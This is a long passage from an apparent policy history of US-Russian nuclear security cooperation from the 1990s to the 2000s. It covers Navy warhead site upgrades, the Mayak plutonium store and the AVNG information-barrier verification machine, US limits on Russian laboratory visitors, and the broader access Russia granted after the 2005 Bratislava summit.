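The programmes may have done the easier tasks first and then slowed down. By the time fences and guard towers had gone up at 33 warhead sites, the Americans had finished the harder work of protecting against insiders at no more than eight, and had not yet visited nine of the 33. The Navy did not take its easy sites first, however. It began with its largest store of fresh fuel and went on to something even more sensitive.

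Some experts think the Navy cooperated because thefts of highly enriched uranium in the early 1990s had frightened it. Talmadge replies that other Russian sites suffered arguably more serious thefts without becoming more open for long. She adds that fear within the Navy cannot explain why officials outside it did not interfere with the programme. The directorate's case supports her, since it asked for 123 kilometres of fence but still kept the Americans away. Fear of theft may have led the Navy to ask for help, but it does not by itself explain why the Navy let the Americans in.

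The effect of the naval programme's small budget is harder to judge. The programme received less than a tenth of the nearly $500 million that the United States spent on nuclear material security from 1996 to 1999, and about $13 million and $9 million in the next two years. Talmadge suggests that officials did not think so little money was worth fighting over. This is more a part of her explanation than an alternative to it, since she thinks the programme's low profile allowed the experts to stay in charge.

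The growth in spending is a partial test of whether larger budgets led the Navy to restrict access. At the average prices GAO gives, the work completed at naval warhead sites by January 2003 would have cost more than $100 million. Either Talmadge's figures leave out the warhead work, or spending rose sharply soon afterwards. NNSA (2006) announced that it had finished its naval upgrades two years early, after greatly speeding up work on Russian military sites following the September 11 attacks. The larger budget evidently did not stop the Navy from granting access, at least once the partners knew each other.

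The most serious objection to Talmadge is that naval fuel stores reveal fewer secrets than weapons buildings. The fuel arrived in finished assemblies, so an engineer could protect and count them without seeing anyone make them. In a weapons plant, the same work could reveal facts about the plutonium that Russia kept secret. GAO attributed the good access at civilian and naval fuel sites partly to Russia having fewer security concerns about them. Some of the gap between 73 percent and zero must therefore come from differences between the sites, and Talmadge's comparison overstates the effect of how the Americans ran the work.

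This objection does not explain the 12th Main Directorate as easily, because there too the Americans wanted to see only fences, gates and guardhouses. An important difference may have been that the directorate treated even the location of a store as secret, whereas a naval base with submarines at its piers is hard to hide. An American who drove up to the fence would have learned the location. American satellites had probably found many of the stores already, but a Russian officer could still get into trouble for confirming where one was.

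### The five shared stores

Officials from the two American departments gave GAO two possible reasons why the Navy had been more welcoming than the directorate. The Energy Department sent civilian security experts to the Navy's sites, while the directorate may have been reluctant to admit American military personnel. The directorate may also have considered its storage sites more sensitive under Russian law than the Navy's operational sites.

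GAO's audit describes five warhead stores, controlled jointly by the Navy and the directorate, that help distinguish between these guesses. The Navy asked the Energy Department to improve them, and the directorate asked the Defense Department to do the same. By January 2003 the Energy Department had carried out rapid upgrades at all five and comprehensive upgrades at one, while the Defense Department had carried out no comprehensive upgrades at any of them.

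The type of site cannot explain that difference, because the sites were the same. The directorate shared control of them, and the work still went ahead. But this evidence is limited. GAO does not say which nine naval sites the Americans had never seen, and up to four of these five stores could have been among them. The Americans must have visited the fifth, the one with comprehensive upgrades, because the department required access before it would start such work. All five were also smaller than the national stores, and the directorate may have felt more strongly about the national ones.

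Even if the sites matched perfectly, several explanations would remain possible. The Navy's projects had a civilian American department, a fixed team, a Russian institute as go-between and an admiral to defend them. The directorate's projects had none of these, as far as the public record shows. Because all four factors differ between the two cases, the comparison cannot show which mattered most or whether any would have worked alone. It can only count against overly broad claims, such as that Russia would never admit Americans to a warhead store.

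The Defense Department had already bought fencing for the warhead sites of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated Russia's land-based nuclear missiles. In 2002 the Ministry of Defence asked the Energy Department to help at these sites too. Energy Department staff had visited two of them by early 2003, although they had not spent years getting to know the Rocket Forces as they had the Navy. Having a civilian partner may therefore have mattered more than old friendships. Or the ministry may have heard from the Navy that the Energy Department's staff were easy to work with.

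## The Mayak plutonium store and measurement that hides secrets

Near the Mayak plutonium works, the United States paid for a new building to store plutonium from dismantled warheads. Minatom kept GAO's auditors out of the works in July 2002, but they toured all of the unfinished store, which was empty and so held no secrets yet. The two governments argued about its future contents. American officials wanted proof that the plutonium came from weapons, but Russia kept the exact composition of its weapons plutonium secret. Scientists from both countries eventually built a machine that could provide part of that proof, showing its results with red and green lamps. They demonstrated it in 2009, three years after Russia had begun to fill the store.

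### Building the store

The Fissile Material Storage Facility, as the store is officially called, began when Russia asked the United States for help, saying it had nowhere secure enough to keep the material from the warheads it was taking apart. According to GAO, the Defense Department agreed in 1992 to pay for a design and in 1993 to help with construction. The Pentagon kept control of the money. Steve Fetter, a physicist who worked at the Pentagon in those years, recalls in the *Steve Fetter Oral History* from Columbia University's AC4 that Mikhailov, the Minatom minister, proposed instead that the Americans send $400 million to a bank account whose number he supplied, and he would get the store built. Fetter's interviewer, Jeffrey Hughes, adds that Mikhailov offered uranium as collateral in case the accounts did not add up.

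The planned store shrank as its cost rose. Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* describes a 1996 design that would hold 50,000 canisters, with 66 tonnes of plutonium and 536 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and cost $275 million. By 2002 the two countries were building only one of the two wings, for 25,000 canisters and 50 tonnes of plutonium, at an expected cost of about $500 million. Nobody found the $250 million needed for the second wing.

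In May 2002, four months before the store was due to be finished, Russia began allowing only ten Americans connected with the project into the region at a time. Construction and security engineers had to postpone trips, and GAO reported that the completion date had slipped to December 2003. Rosatom, Minatom's successor, later said that construction had finished that month and that the United States had spent $397.5 million, almost exactly what Mikhailov had asked for.

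The store then stood empty for two and a half years. According to *Excess plutonium problems* (2005), Duma deputies said the site was vulnerable to attack, and local people protested because they believed the United States was bringing in 20,000 containers of its own plutonium. Most agreements about the store had moved out of public view because of rumours that Americans were taking control of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia began loading the store on 11 July 2006.

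Russia put much less plutonium in the store than the Americans had planned for. Bellona reported in December 2004 that Alexander Rumyantsev, then the head of Rosatom, had cut the amount from 50 tonnes to 25. Russia had promised the United States that it would dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, and he counted 9 tonnes from its last production reactors towards that total, which left 25 for Mayak. He could do this because the two governments had never signed an agreement on the store's form. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) also puts the amount in the store at 25 tonnes.

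### The terms of inspection

American and Russian negotiators drafted terms for monitoring the store. Hafemeister describes a plan for six American visits a year. The visitors could download data from the sensors that tracked each container on its way in. Once a year they could select up to 120 storage shafts at random, about 4 percent of the total, check the tags there against Mayak's records, and scan one container from each shaft. Except in an emergency, Russia would not remove material until it had negotiated ways to assure the United States that the material would not go back into weapons.

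The draft did not settle what the scan could measure. Congress expected confirmation that the material was usable in weapons. The Defense Department also wanted to know that it came from dismantled warheads, since Russia could otherwise fill an American-built store with surplus plutonium and keep its warheads. GAO had warned in 1999 that the department had no agreement on how to confirm this, and the department still had none in 2003.

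It isn't clear whether the United States and Russia ever reached a transparency agreement for the store. According to NTI's *Mayak Production Association*, they resolved their disagreements on transparency, access and liability before loading began. But independent analysts at the time had seen no sign of a transparency agreement, and one suggested that the United States might have given up on it and decided that secure storage mattered more. No published account describes American inspectors scanning containers there.

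Russia's plan for preparing the plutonium made its origin hard to prove. A warhead's plutonium core, or pit, has a secret shape. The Russians planned to recast the pits as two-kilogram balls and put two in each canister, which would hide the shape but also remove the best evidence that the metal had been in a warhead. American inspectors would have had to measure the pits when the pits arrived at the recasting plant. Hafemeister thought Washington had relaxed this demand by the time he wrote. Russia had turned down the Defense Department's offer of $650 million for such a plant, probably to protect secrets.

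Recasting would not hide the metal's composition. Plutonium for weapons is mostly plutonium-239, with a small share of a heavier form, plutonium-240, which builds up the longer the fuel stays in a reactor. Someone who knew the ratio of the two could infer something about how Russia ran its reactors, and perhaps about how pure its weapon designers needed the metal to be. Russia planned to mix plutonium from different stocks before anyone measured it. A visitor would then learn the mixture's ratio, which might not match any warhead's.

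### How much a detector can learn

Russian officials had seen what an ordinary radiation detector could reveal. In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists held one against a nuclear cruise missile on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, in the Black Sea. Fetter, who was one of them, recalls that staff from the Soviet weapons laboratories opposed the measurement, that Mikhail Gorbachev overruled them, and that the visitors had a limit of five minutes. The scientists measured for 24 minutes. The readings showed plutonium, uranium and traces of uranium-232, which meant that the uranium in the warhead must have passed through a reactor before the Soviets enriched it.

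An information barrier lets the detector collect this kind of detail but hides it from the visitor. The two sides first agree on a set of attributes, which are properties the object must have if its owner has described it truthfully, and on a threshold for each. A computer behind the barrier compares the measurements with the thresholds and shows the visitor only whether the object passes.

The parties have to fix the thresholds beforehand. If a visitor could ask whether the ratio was below 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075, each answer would narrow the range, and after a few rounds the visitor would nearly know the secret number.

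The best-documented machine of this kind is the AVNG, which the weapons institute at Sarov built with American money. Razinkov, Livke and colleagues describe it in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*. Technicians put a sealed canister into a chamber surrounded by 164 neutron-detecting tubes, next to a germanium detector for gamma rays. This equipment stands in a shielded room, connected by optical fibres to a panel outside with three pairs of red and green lamps.

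The first pair of lamps shows whether the gamma rays include the energies characteristic of plutonium. For the second pair, the computer calculates the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 from gamma rays in a narrow band of energies, and the green lamp lights if the ratio is below 0.1. The United States and Russia had used the same figure to define weapon-grade plutonium in their *Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2000). The third green lamp lights if the canister holds more than two kilograms of plutonium. To estimate the mass, the machine counts neutrons, most of which come from plutonium-240 atoms that split on their own, and then uses the ratio to calculate the total mass of plutonium.

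One of the test sources at Sarov weighed 3,500 grams and was 91.5 percent plutonium-239 and 6.6 percent plutonium-240. Dividing 6.6 by 91.5 gives a ratio of 0.072, which passes. The source contained about 231 grams of plutonium-240. At that ratio, plutonium-240 makes up 6.7 percent of the two forms combined, so their total mass is 231 divided by 0.067, or about 3,400 grams, which also passes. This simplified calculation leaves out the other forms of plutonium in the source. The panel shows three green lamps and no numbers, and it would show the same lamps for a 2.1-kilogram source with a ratio of 0.09.

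The mass test would fail without the ratio. Another source weighed 1,000 grams but was 17.2 percent plutonium-240, so it contained 172 grams of that isotope. Two kilograms of the purer metal would contain only 132 grams. Judged by neutron count alone, the smaller source would have appeared to be the larger one.

| Test source | Ratio | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
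| 3.5 kg | 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg | 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg | 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |
| 2 kg | 0.10 | Green | On the threshold | On the threshold |

Even three green lamps would not have shown the Americans where the plutonium came from. Russia was still running three reactors that made about a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium a year, and four kilograms of it would have passed every test. Fetter favored comparing each object with a template, a stored measurement of a real warhead part, because a match would be much stronger evidence. But the template would contain many secrets, and the two sides would have to agree on how to protect it and how to confirm that it came from a real warhead.

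### Trusting the machine

The host needs certification, the process of establishing that the machine leaks no secrets, and the visitor needs authentication, which establishes that its results are genuine. If the visitor builds the machine, the host may suspect a hidden memory or transmitter. If the host builds it, the visitor may suspect a hidden switch that turns the lamps green for a lump of lead.

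Inspecting the measuring machine before use gives assurance only until the other side next handles it. The host also has good reason to stop the visitor from taking the machine apart afterwards, because it may still hold data from a secret object.

The host built the machine at Sarov, so the main difficulty was persuading the Americans that they could trust its results. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the two teams addressed this. They wrote the specifications together, and the Americans followed the project from the first concept to the tests. The machine also had an open mode, which showed the full measurements on a monitor, for plutonium that was not secret. Canisters for the open mode had grooves cut in their sides, and the machine showed the data only if its sensors detected the grooves.

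The Americans still needed to know that the machine behaved the same way in secret mode, so the designers used two computers. One controlled the display and had the information about which kind of canister was inside. The other made the measurements without that information, because data could pass from it to the control computer but not back. This makes it harder to program the machine to falsify results only when the display is off, though a rigged program could perhaps still recognise the test sources by their radiation.

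The electronics came in simple standard modules, partly so that visitors could choose some at random to examine. Suppose a host supplies ten copies of a module, and the visitor picks one for the machine and takes nine home. If the host has tampered with one copy, he has a one in ten chance of getting it into the machine unnoticed. If he has tampered with two, the visitor is certain to take at least one of them home. This works only if the visitor can recognise a tampered module. Thron and colleagues accept that authentication will not generally give complete confidence and recommend many partial checks instead.

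### The Trilateral Initiative and the Sarov demonstration

The machine came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) launched in 1996. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants for the United Nations system. IAEA (2001) describes the aim as a new system for verifying material that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. Some IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, so the machine had to protect the secrets from them too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and JAEA (2016) lists compliance with that rule among the initiative's purposes.

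The three parties agreed on what the machine should measure and drafted a model inspection agreement. But after five years, none of them had made any legal commitment (Shea 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). The initiative ended in 2002. The American and Russian laboratories continued to work on the machine, which the United States paid for (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*).

In June 2009 the Sarov institute demonstrated the machine over three days. The Americans sat in a conference room in an unrestricted part of the institute while Russian operators ran the tests in a secure area, and every afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work. The video resembled the photographs and certificates that the two countries had argued over in the 1990s, but the Americans now had ways to test it. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that each morning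 the visitors handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also telephoned the operators and told them to smile and wave at the camera, and they chose one of the sources to be measured.

The two sides took similar care with the plutonium. Mayak made the four sources, and the physics institute at Obninsk measured them and sealed them in canisters. American scientists checked the Obninsk data, and the seals were still intact at Sarov.

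The lamps showed the correct result every time. Operators also tried a decoy that contained no plutonium but gave off neutrons and a wide range of gamma rays. The machine shut itself down as designed when they opened a door during a secret measurement, when they pressed the emergency stop and when they cut the power. At the Americans' request, they tried to calibrate it with an empty canister, and the calibration failed, as it should have.

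The tests had important gaps. Kondratov and colleagues do not report any measurement of the two-kilogram source, which lay exactly on both thresholds and would have been the hardest to judge. The operators made only one plutonium measurement in secret mode. They did this by filling in the groove on a canister they had just measured in open mode, so everyone already knew what was in it. Nobody put a real warhead part into the machine. The people who designed and built the machine also wrote the published accounts.

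### Why it stayed a demonstration

By June 2009 the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years, and no agreement between the two countries called for such a machine. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin planned a treaty that would have covered the destruction of warheads. Their successors signed a much simpler one in 2002, and Hafemeister notes that its negotiators did not consider these monitoring methods.

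Simpler measurements that protected secrets did come into regular use when a treaty required them. From 1988, American inspectors had to check that Soviet canisters held a permitted missile with one warhead rather than a banned one with three. They measured the pattern of neutrons outside the canister, which differed between the two missiles but revealed nothing important about the warhead's design. This was easier than checking plutonium, but the inspectors also had a treaty right to do it.

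Money may also have mattered. Under a deal signed in 1993, the United States bought uranium from Russian warheads after Russia had diluted it into reactor fuel. Russia accepted closer monitoring once the Americans had paid $100 million in advance. It allowed up to 24 inspections a year, a permanent monitoring office, and measurements of the uranium's composition. Russia expected billions of dollars more from future sales, so it had a reason to keep the inspectors satisfied. At Mayak, the Pentagon had committed $349 million by October 2002 without settling how it would check the contents, which left it little to bargain with.

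Hafemeister cites Bunn on the failure of wider talks about nuclear stockpiles in 1995. Bunn also blames the lack of American incentives, along with the long Russian tradition of secrecy and the reluctance of many American officials to open their own sites. A machine with coloured lamps can help with secrecy, but it doesn't give either government a reason to want inspections.

The United States did finish other work at Mayak without knowing where the plutonium came from. NNSA (2008) announced that it had finished security upgrades at a different large store there, which held plutonium and highly enriched uranium. That project was meant to prevent theft, so plutonium from warheads needed the same protection as any other plutonium.

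### Work since 2025

In 2025 Russia withdrew from the agreement on disposing of its surplus weapons plutonium, which was meant to cover the 25 tonnes in the Mayak store. ANS's *Russia withdraws from 25-year-old weapons-grade plutonium agreement* lists Russia's reasons, including American sanctions, American support for Ukraine, and a change in the American disposal method that Russia had not approved. Research on verification has continued anyway. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes an April 2026 workshop that included an exercise on verifying warheads without exposing classified information.

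Some of the new research deals with records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that each country publish coded entries for its individual warheads, several times a day if necessary. The code hides each entry, and the country cannot change it later without being caught. An attached mathematical proof shows that the entries comply with the treaty's limits without revealing their contents. The method can catch a country that contradicts its own records, but inspectors would still need to measure real objects to find out whether the records were true.

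Other researchers are trying to do without the computer behind the barrier. A method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is supposed to hide the warhead's design through the physics of the measurement itself, partly because the detector does not form an image. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) examines mathematically what someone could still reconstruct from such measurements.

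*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the Sarov machine. Its apparatus keeps the information barrier but builds it from analogue circuits, because nobody can yet fully inspect the microscopic parts of a modern digital chip. The same limitation weakens the random checks planned for the AVNG, since a visitor could take home a rigged module and find nothing wrong with it. The new apparatus sends a beam of neutrons through the object and records how many get through at energies that particular isotopes absorb. It correctly passed genuine samples of highly enriched uranium. The experimenters had no plutonium to test, but they expect the same equipment to work with it at different neutron energies.

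## American limits on Russian visitors and on aid

From 1994 to 1996, Russians made 2,237 visits to the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, and the US Energy Department obtained background checks for about a fifth of them. In November 1999, after a scandal about Chinese spying, Congress barred Russians and many other foreigners from the laboratories for almost a year. American suspicion also limited aid to Russia. In 2002, the Defense Department could not sign new contracts for eight months because the administration doubted that Russia was keeping its arms control promises. In January 2003, new guidelines ended most help to bases with deployed warheads.

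### Russian visitors before 1998

The Energy Department kept a list of 25 "sensitive" countries, which included Russia, China and Iran but also Israel and Ukraine. GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) describes how the department screened their citizens. Each laboratory was supposed to send visitors' names to headquarters, which could ask the FBI and the CIA for any damaging information on them. Anyone staying more than 30 days needed a completed check before arriving.

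Los Alamos and Sandia found the checks slow and expensive, and some visits fell through because the results had not come back. In August 1994 they began using an exemption that limited checks to visitors who would enter a secret area or discuss a sensitive subject. Los Alamos had signed its first nuclear security contracts at Sarov two months earlier, and the exemption must have made it easier to invite Russians back. Livermore did not ask for an exemption.

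| Laboratory | Russian visits, 1994–96 | Background checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 653 | 302 | 46% |
| Los Alamos | 1,110 | 116 | 10% |
| Sandia | 474 | 33 | 7% |

About 4 percent of the checks on visitors from sensitive countries turned up something unfavourable. Even then, the department rarely refused a visit. It might instead order a closer escort, shorten the stay or limit which buildings the visitor could enter. GAO also found that 13 people with suspected intelligence connections had entered Los Alamos or Sandia without a check. It did not give their nationalities and could not confirm that any of these visits had harmed American security.

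Only about 5 to 10 percent of foreign visitors entered areas where the laboratories did secret work, and those visitors had escorts. Most of the others went to less protected areas, where Los Alamos let foreigners stay after hours without an escort to preserve what one official called a "campus atmosphere". At Sarov in 1993, by contrast, technicians had stood in a ring around the visiting Americans. Staff at one US laboratory left six boxes marked as sensitive in a hallway that foreign visitors used. A newsletter containing classified information went to 11 foreign visitors. Los Alamos had one counterintelligence officer in 1996.

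GAO recommended more checks. The Energy Department agreed, but replied that foreign intelligence services increasingly relied on people who were not intelligence officers and would have clean records. The FSB had a similar worry about Americans who came to Russia as businessmen or charity workers.

Other American agencies had relaxed too. In 2000 a small team under Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, reviewed the laboratories for Congress. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000) criticizes the Pentagon's intelligence agency for giving Russian military intelligence officers badges after the Cold War that let them walk around unescorted. It adds that the CIA abruptly stopped aggressively recruiting Russian intelligence officers. In those years the FSB believed that Western services were doing more in Russia than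 before.

### The Chinese spying scandal

The relaxed period ended because of concerns about China. In 1995 American officials began to worry that China had obtained weapons information from the laboratories a decade earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *PDD/NSC 61 Energy Department Counterintelligence* (1998). President Clinton ordered a new counterintelligence programme at the Energy Department in February 1998, and Edward Curran, an experienced FBI official, took charge of it that April.

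In autumn 1999 Curran described the changes to a U.S. House subcommittee. He had started with seven full-time federal employees at headquarters and now had a staff of 130, including contractors and people from the intelligence agencies. His budget had grown from $7.6 million in 1998 to $39.2 million for 2000. He had also assigned a counterintelligence officer to each of the main programmes with Russia, including the material protection programme and the Nuclear Cities Initiative, to brief travellers before their trips and question them afterwards.

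By then the worry about China had become a public scandal. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported in May 1999 that poor security at the department had allowed China to acquire classified information on seven types of American warhead. The FBI was also investigating Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist suspected of passing warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data.

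The new programme was probably less complete than Curran's testimony suggests. He said his office had implemented about three quarters of its 46 recommendations. The Redmond panel found that the department called a measure "implemented" once it had issued the order. In September 1999, for example, the department said it had implemented a plan to contact all employees who had met people from sensitive countries, but the laboratories had not yet carried it out.

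American scientists resented being suspected themselves. Congress required lie detector tests for staff in the most secret programmes, and employees at Livermore wore buttons urging colleagues to refuse. The panel heard the complaint, "You trusted me to win the Cold War, now you don't?" Talmadge writes that the State Department also put onerous restrictions on scientists' travel to Russia. Many laboratory staff feared losing their jobs if they discussed the material protection programme with outsiders without permission.

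### The retired officers at the laboratories

Nikolay Zelenkin of the FSB claimed that intelligence officers were working at American laboratories as "retired military". Curran's new staff may explain part of this claim. He hired a retired FBI agent for each of the five weapons laboratories, and Zelenkin said the hiring began at about the time Curran took over. Curran had wanted government employees to run counterintelligence there, but the laboratories persuaded him that their own employees would be more acceptable to the staff. A former FBI agent could therefore appear in Russian files as an employee of Los Alamos.

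Some newcomers did have military backgrounds. The department had hired a dozen retired officers of the FBI, the CIA and military intelligence to inspect counterintelligence at the laboratories. Its new head of security, Eugene Habiger, was a retired Air Force general.

But this link between Zelenkin's claim and Curran's staff is an inference. Neither Curran nor the Redmond panel mentions the FSB's accusation or says that any of these men went to Sarov. The counterintelligence chiefs at the laboratories came from the FBI, not the armed forces, and the dozen inspectors worked at American sites. A laboratory that helped Russia with fences and guard forces also had an ordinary reason to employ former soldiers.

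If Zelenkin did mean Curran's people, he was right that they came from the "special services" but mostly wrong about their purpose, which was to stop foreign services from recruiting Americans. Their work also produced intelligence. Curran's analysts used the department's dealings with sensitive countries to assess the threat from foreign spies. He told the subcommittee that the department had "a wealth of information" that nobody had analysed, and that his analysts' reports were important to the intelligence agencies as well. Some of what travellers said after trips to Russia therefore probably reached those agencies, at least in these reports.

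The laboratories also did considerable secret work directly for American intelligence agencies. The Redmond panel found that Livermore's counterintelligence chief learned of these projects only "by mistake" or "by accident". The panel did not connect this work with the visits to Russia. But a laboratory official who assured the Russians that no colleague was working for an intelligence agency might not have known whether this was true.

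### The ban on visitors and the demand for equal treatment

The Cox report affected Russian visitors within weeks. Kenneth Luongo, who had run the Energy Department's arms control office, listed three early cases in the Arms Control Association's *Don't Let Furor From Cox Report Undermine U.S.-Russian Cooperation*. One laboratory withdrew its invitation to a senior Russian scientist who had no intelligence connections. Another laboratory's Washington office turned away a Russian military officer. Delays in background checks forced the two sides to postpone a major meeting. Luongo supported the cooperation and had helped build it, but he fairly points out that neither the Cox committee nor any other public official report had accused Russian visitors of obtaining weapons secrets at the laboratories.

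Congress went further and banned visits to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia by citizens of sensitive countries, starting in November 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000), the ban also prohibited contact with laboratory scientists and use of the laboratories' computers. The government approved a limited number of exceptions. The ban ended on 12 October 2000, 45 days after the Energy Department certified that its visitor controls met the new requirements.

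Russians made about 750 visits a year to the three laboratories in the mid-1990s, so the ban probably stopped or delayed hundreds of trips. American work at Russian sites continued, so the ban did not end all contact. The Redmond panel approved of the ban as "shock therapy" that had made the laboratories take the risk from visitors seriously. At Livermore, the counterintelligence chief became one of four officials who had to agree before the director could ask for an exception.

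The ban came at an awkward time for the Americans negotiating access in Russia. Two months after the Energy Department suspended new contracts at six Russian weapons sites for lack of access, American law barred Russians from the laboratories that had started the cooperation. In early 2000, with the ban in force, the department offered to hold a workshop at an American nuclear site to show Russian officials what kind of access it wanted. It could still have done so at a site the ban did not cover.

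Even before the ban, the United States asked for more access than it gave. It limited visits involving secret nuclear weapons information mainly to people from Britain and other NATO countries. Russians could not expect to see the most secret parts of Los Alamos, but Americans wanted to enter the equivalent parts of Sarov. The Americans could answer that they were paying to protect Russian plutonium, while Russia was not being asked to pay for security at Los Alamos. But Russian officials had applied a stricter standard of equality at Mayak, where they placed the same limits on American visitors that Russian visitors faced at Hanford.

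Bukharin writes that Russian officials attached considerable importance to formal, equal relations. He describes one case in which visits did go both ways. While the two governments negotiated an agreement to exchange classified information about dismantling warheads, each sent experts to check that the other could protect the secrets it received.

Luongo predicted that the new American restrictions would embolden Russians who already saw the cooperation as a cover for spying. This is plausible, but the FSB had been tightening its own rules since late 1995, so the American ban cannot have started that trend. The ban probably made the American demand for entry harder to defend in Moscow.

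### Limits on the aid itself

Congress had always attached conditions to the aid. Under the 1991 act, a country had to be committed to complying with arms control agreements and to forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs. The arms control condition caused the 2002 halt, which arose from doubts about Russia's chemical and biological weapons.

Moscow's record on biological weapons gave members of Congress good reason to distrust it, but the halt in aid also delayed protection for nuclear warheads. The 12th Main Directorate, which stored the warheads, had no authority over biological laboratories and could do nothing to settle the dispute.

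The guidelines of January 2003 reflected officials' older fear that American help might improve Russia's military capability. According to GAO's *Additional Russian Cooperation Needed to Facilitate U.S. Efforts to Improve Security* (2003), the guidelines generally prohibited help to operational sites, where Russia kept warheads with its missiles or bombs. Officials may have reasoned that American money for a fence freed Russian money for weapons.

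The rule mainly affected the Russian Navy, which had been the most welcoming partner. The Energy Department had planned to finish its work at the Navy's warhead sites by 2006, and most of these sites were operational. It decided to stop helping many sites where it had installed only the first round of equipment. At 20 of the 33 sites with that equipment, the department had not begun installing the fuller set that protected against insiders. The rule therefore left some bases with better fences and gates but little new protection against theft by staff.

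This was a poor trade-off for the United States. Any military benefit to Russia was indirect, since a motion sensor at a submarine pier does not make a missile more accurate. A warhead stolen from the pier would be as dangerous as one stolen from a storage bunker. The Americans had also spent years persuading Russian officers that the programme was meant to prevent theft, and were now treating the same equipment as a possible contribution to Russia's war plans.

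### Secrets between the intelligence services

Each government also kept information from the other that might have helped stop the spread of weapons. From the mid-1990s the United States told Russia that some Russian institutes had ties to Iran. Bukharin reports that the FSB investigated, found no criminal activity and complained that the American information was too vague to use. American intelligence agencies were reluctant to be more specific because they feared the FSB would warn the institutes, which would spoil American investigations and make it harder to collect intelligence there.

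Neither service could easily break this deadlock. Without details, the FSB could truthfully say that it had found nothing, and the Americans could take that answer as a sign that it was protecting the institutes. The FSB must also have learned from the warnings that American intelligence was watching Russian research institutes, which would have supported its suspicion of American visitors. The press alleged that rogue FSB officers had helped arrange deals with Iran, but the FSB also disrupted some Iranian attempts to buy Russian missile technology, so it was not simply shielding the trade.

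In the early 1990s, the CIA tried to build a relationship with Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Yevgeny Primakov, who then headed the SVR, said many of his officers had mixed feelings or were opposed. The CIA had doubts about working with men who had spent their careers operating against the United States. The arrest of Aldrich Ames in February 1994 badly damaged the relationship.

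Ames's arrest did not stop the nuclear laboratories, which signed their first security contracts four months later. The scientists did not depend on the two spy services for contacts, and officials in both capitals still wanted the work. The Redmond panel later cited the CIA's training after his arrest as a model for the laboratories.

After the September 2001 attacks, the FSB and the CIA exchanged intelligence to help American operations against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. This intelligence was easier to share than information about Iran's suppliers, because neither service had to reveal what it knew about institutes in the other's country.

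## Wider access after 2005 and the end of cooperation in 2014

In January 2003, Americans could not enter about three quarters of the buildings in Russia's nuclear weapons complex. By early 2007 the US Energy Department had access to almost every building in a joint plan for 20 sites, and Russia had offered 15 more warhead sites for American upgrades. Two warhead plants with hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material stayed closed to Americans. In October 2012 Russia said it would not extend the Nunn-Lugar agreement in its existing form, and in December 2014 it stopped most of the remaining work.

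### The Bratislava summit

Presidents Bush and Putin met in Bratislava, Slovakia, on 24 February 2005. *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and President Vladimir V. Putin* (Bush and Putin, 2005) called nuclear terrorism one of the gravest threats facing their countries. It also said that nuclear facilities in both countries met current security requirements, but that the two governments must keep raising those requirements. This wording let Russia accept more help without admitting that it could not protect its own stockpile.

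The presidents agreed to oversee progress personally and review it at their later meetings that year, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russia Joint Fact Sheet* (2005). Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman and Alexander Rumyantsev, the head of Rosatom, led a joint working group, which sent Bush its first report in June (White House, *Statement on Nuclear Security Cooperation with Russia*, 2005). That month their agencies signed a Joint Action Plan, which set out the remaining work at 20 civilian and weapons sites and a deadline of 2008.

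The Energy Department had already been aiming for 2008, but now Russia shared the deadline. The reporting probably mattered more because, unlike the suspension of 1999, it put pressure on the officials who controlled access. After Bratislava, the head of Rosatom had to explain delays to his own president, so refusing visitors became riskier for mid-level officials.

### How much opened

By the end of September 2006, 92 of the 124 buildings in the weapons complex where the Energy Department planned to work had at least rapid upgrades, according to counts GAO published in February 2007. The department had finished all its planned work at 41 of these buildings, up from only 14 in January 2003.

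The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's progress. The department now counted some storage areas inside large buildings as separate buildings, and the figure of 124 excluded the two plants where Russia refused all work. The department also told Congress that a building was "secured" once it had rapid upgrades, which did little to stop theft by employees. GAO called this measure potentially misleading. Even so, the number of finished buildings had roughly tripled in less than four years.

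Work on warheads had spread beyond the Navy to the Strategic Rocket Forces and the 12th Main Directorate, which had once refused to say where its storage sites were.

| Warhead sites | Upgraded by September 2006 | Planned by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent stores | 17 | 24 |
| Temporary sites, such as rail transfer points | 45 | 11 |
| Total | 62 | 35 |

The Energy Department had upgraded 50 of the 62 sites and the Defense Department 12. They had spent about $920 million on warhead security, including rail transport of warheads. The two departments, which had followed different policies until 2003, now used common designs and wrote joint letters to the Russian Ministry of Defence. Defense Department officials said the common designs made it easier to turn down Russian requests for extra equipment.

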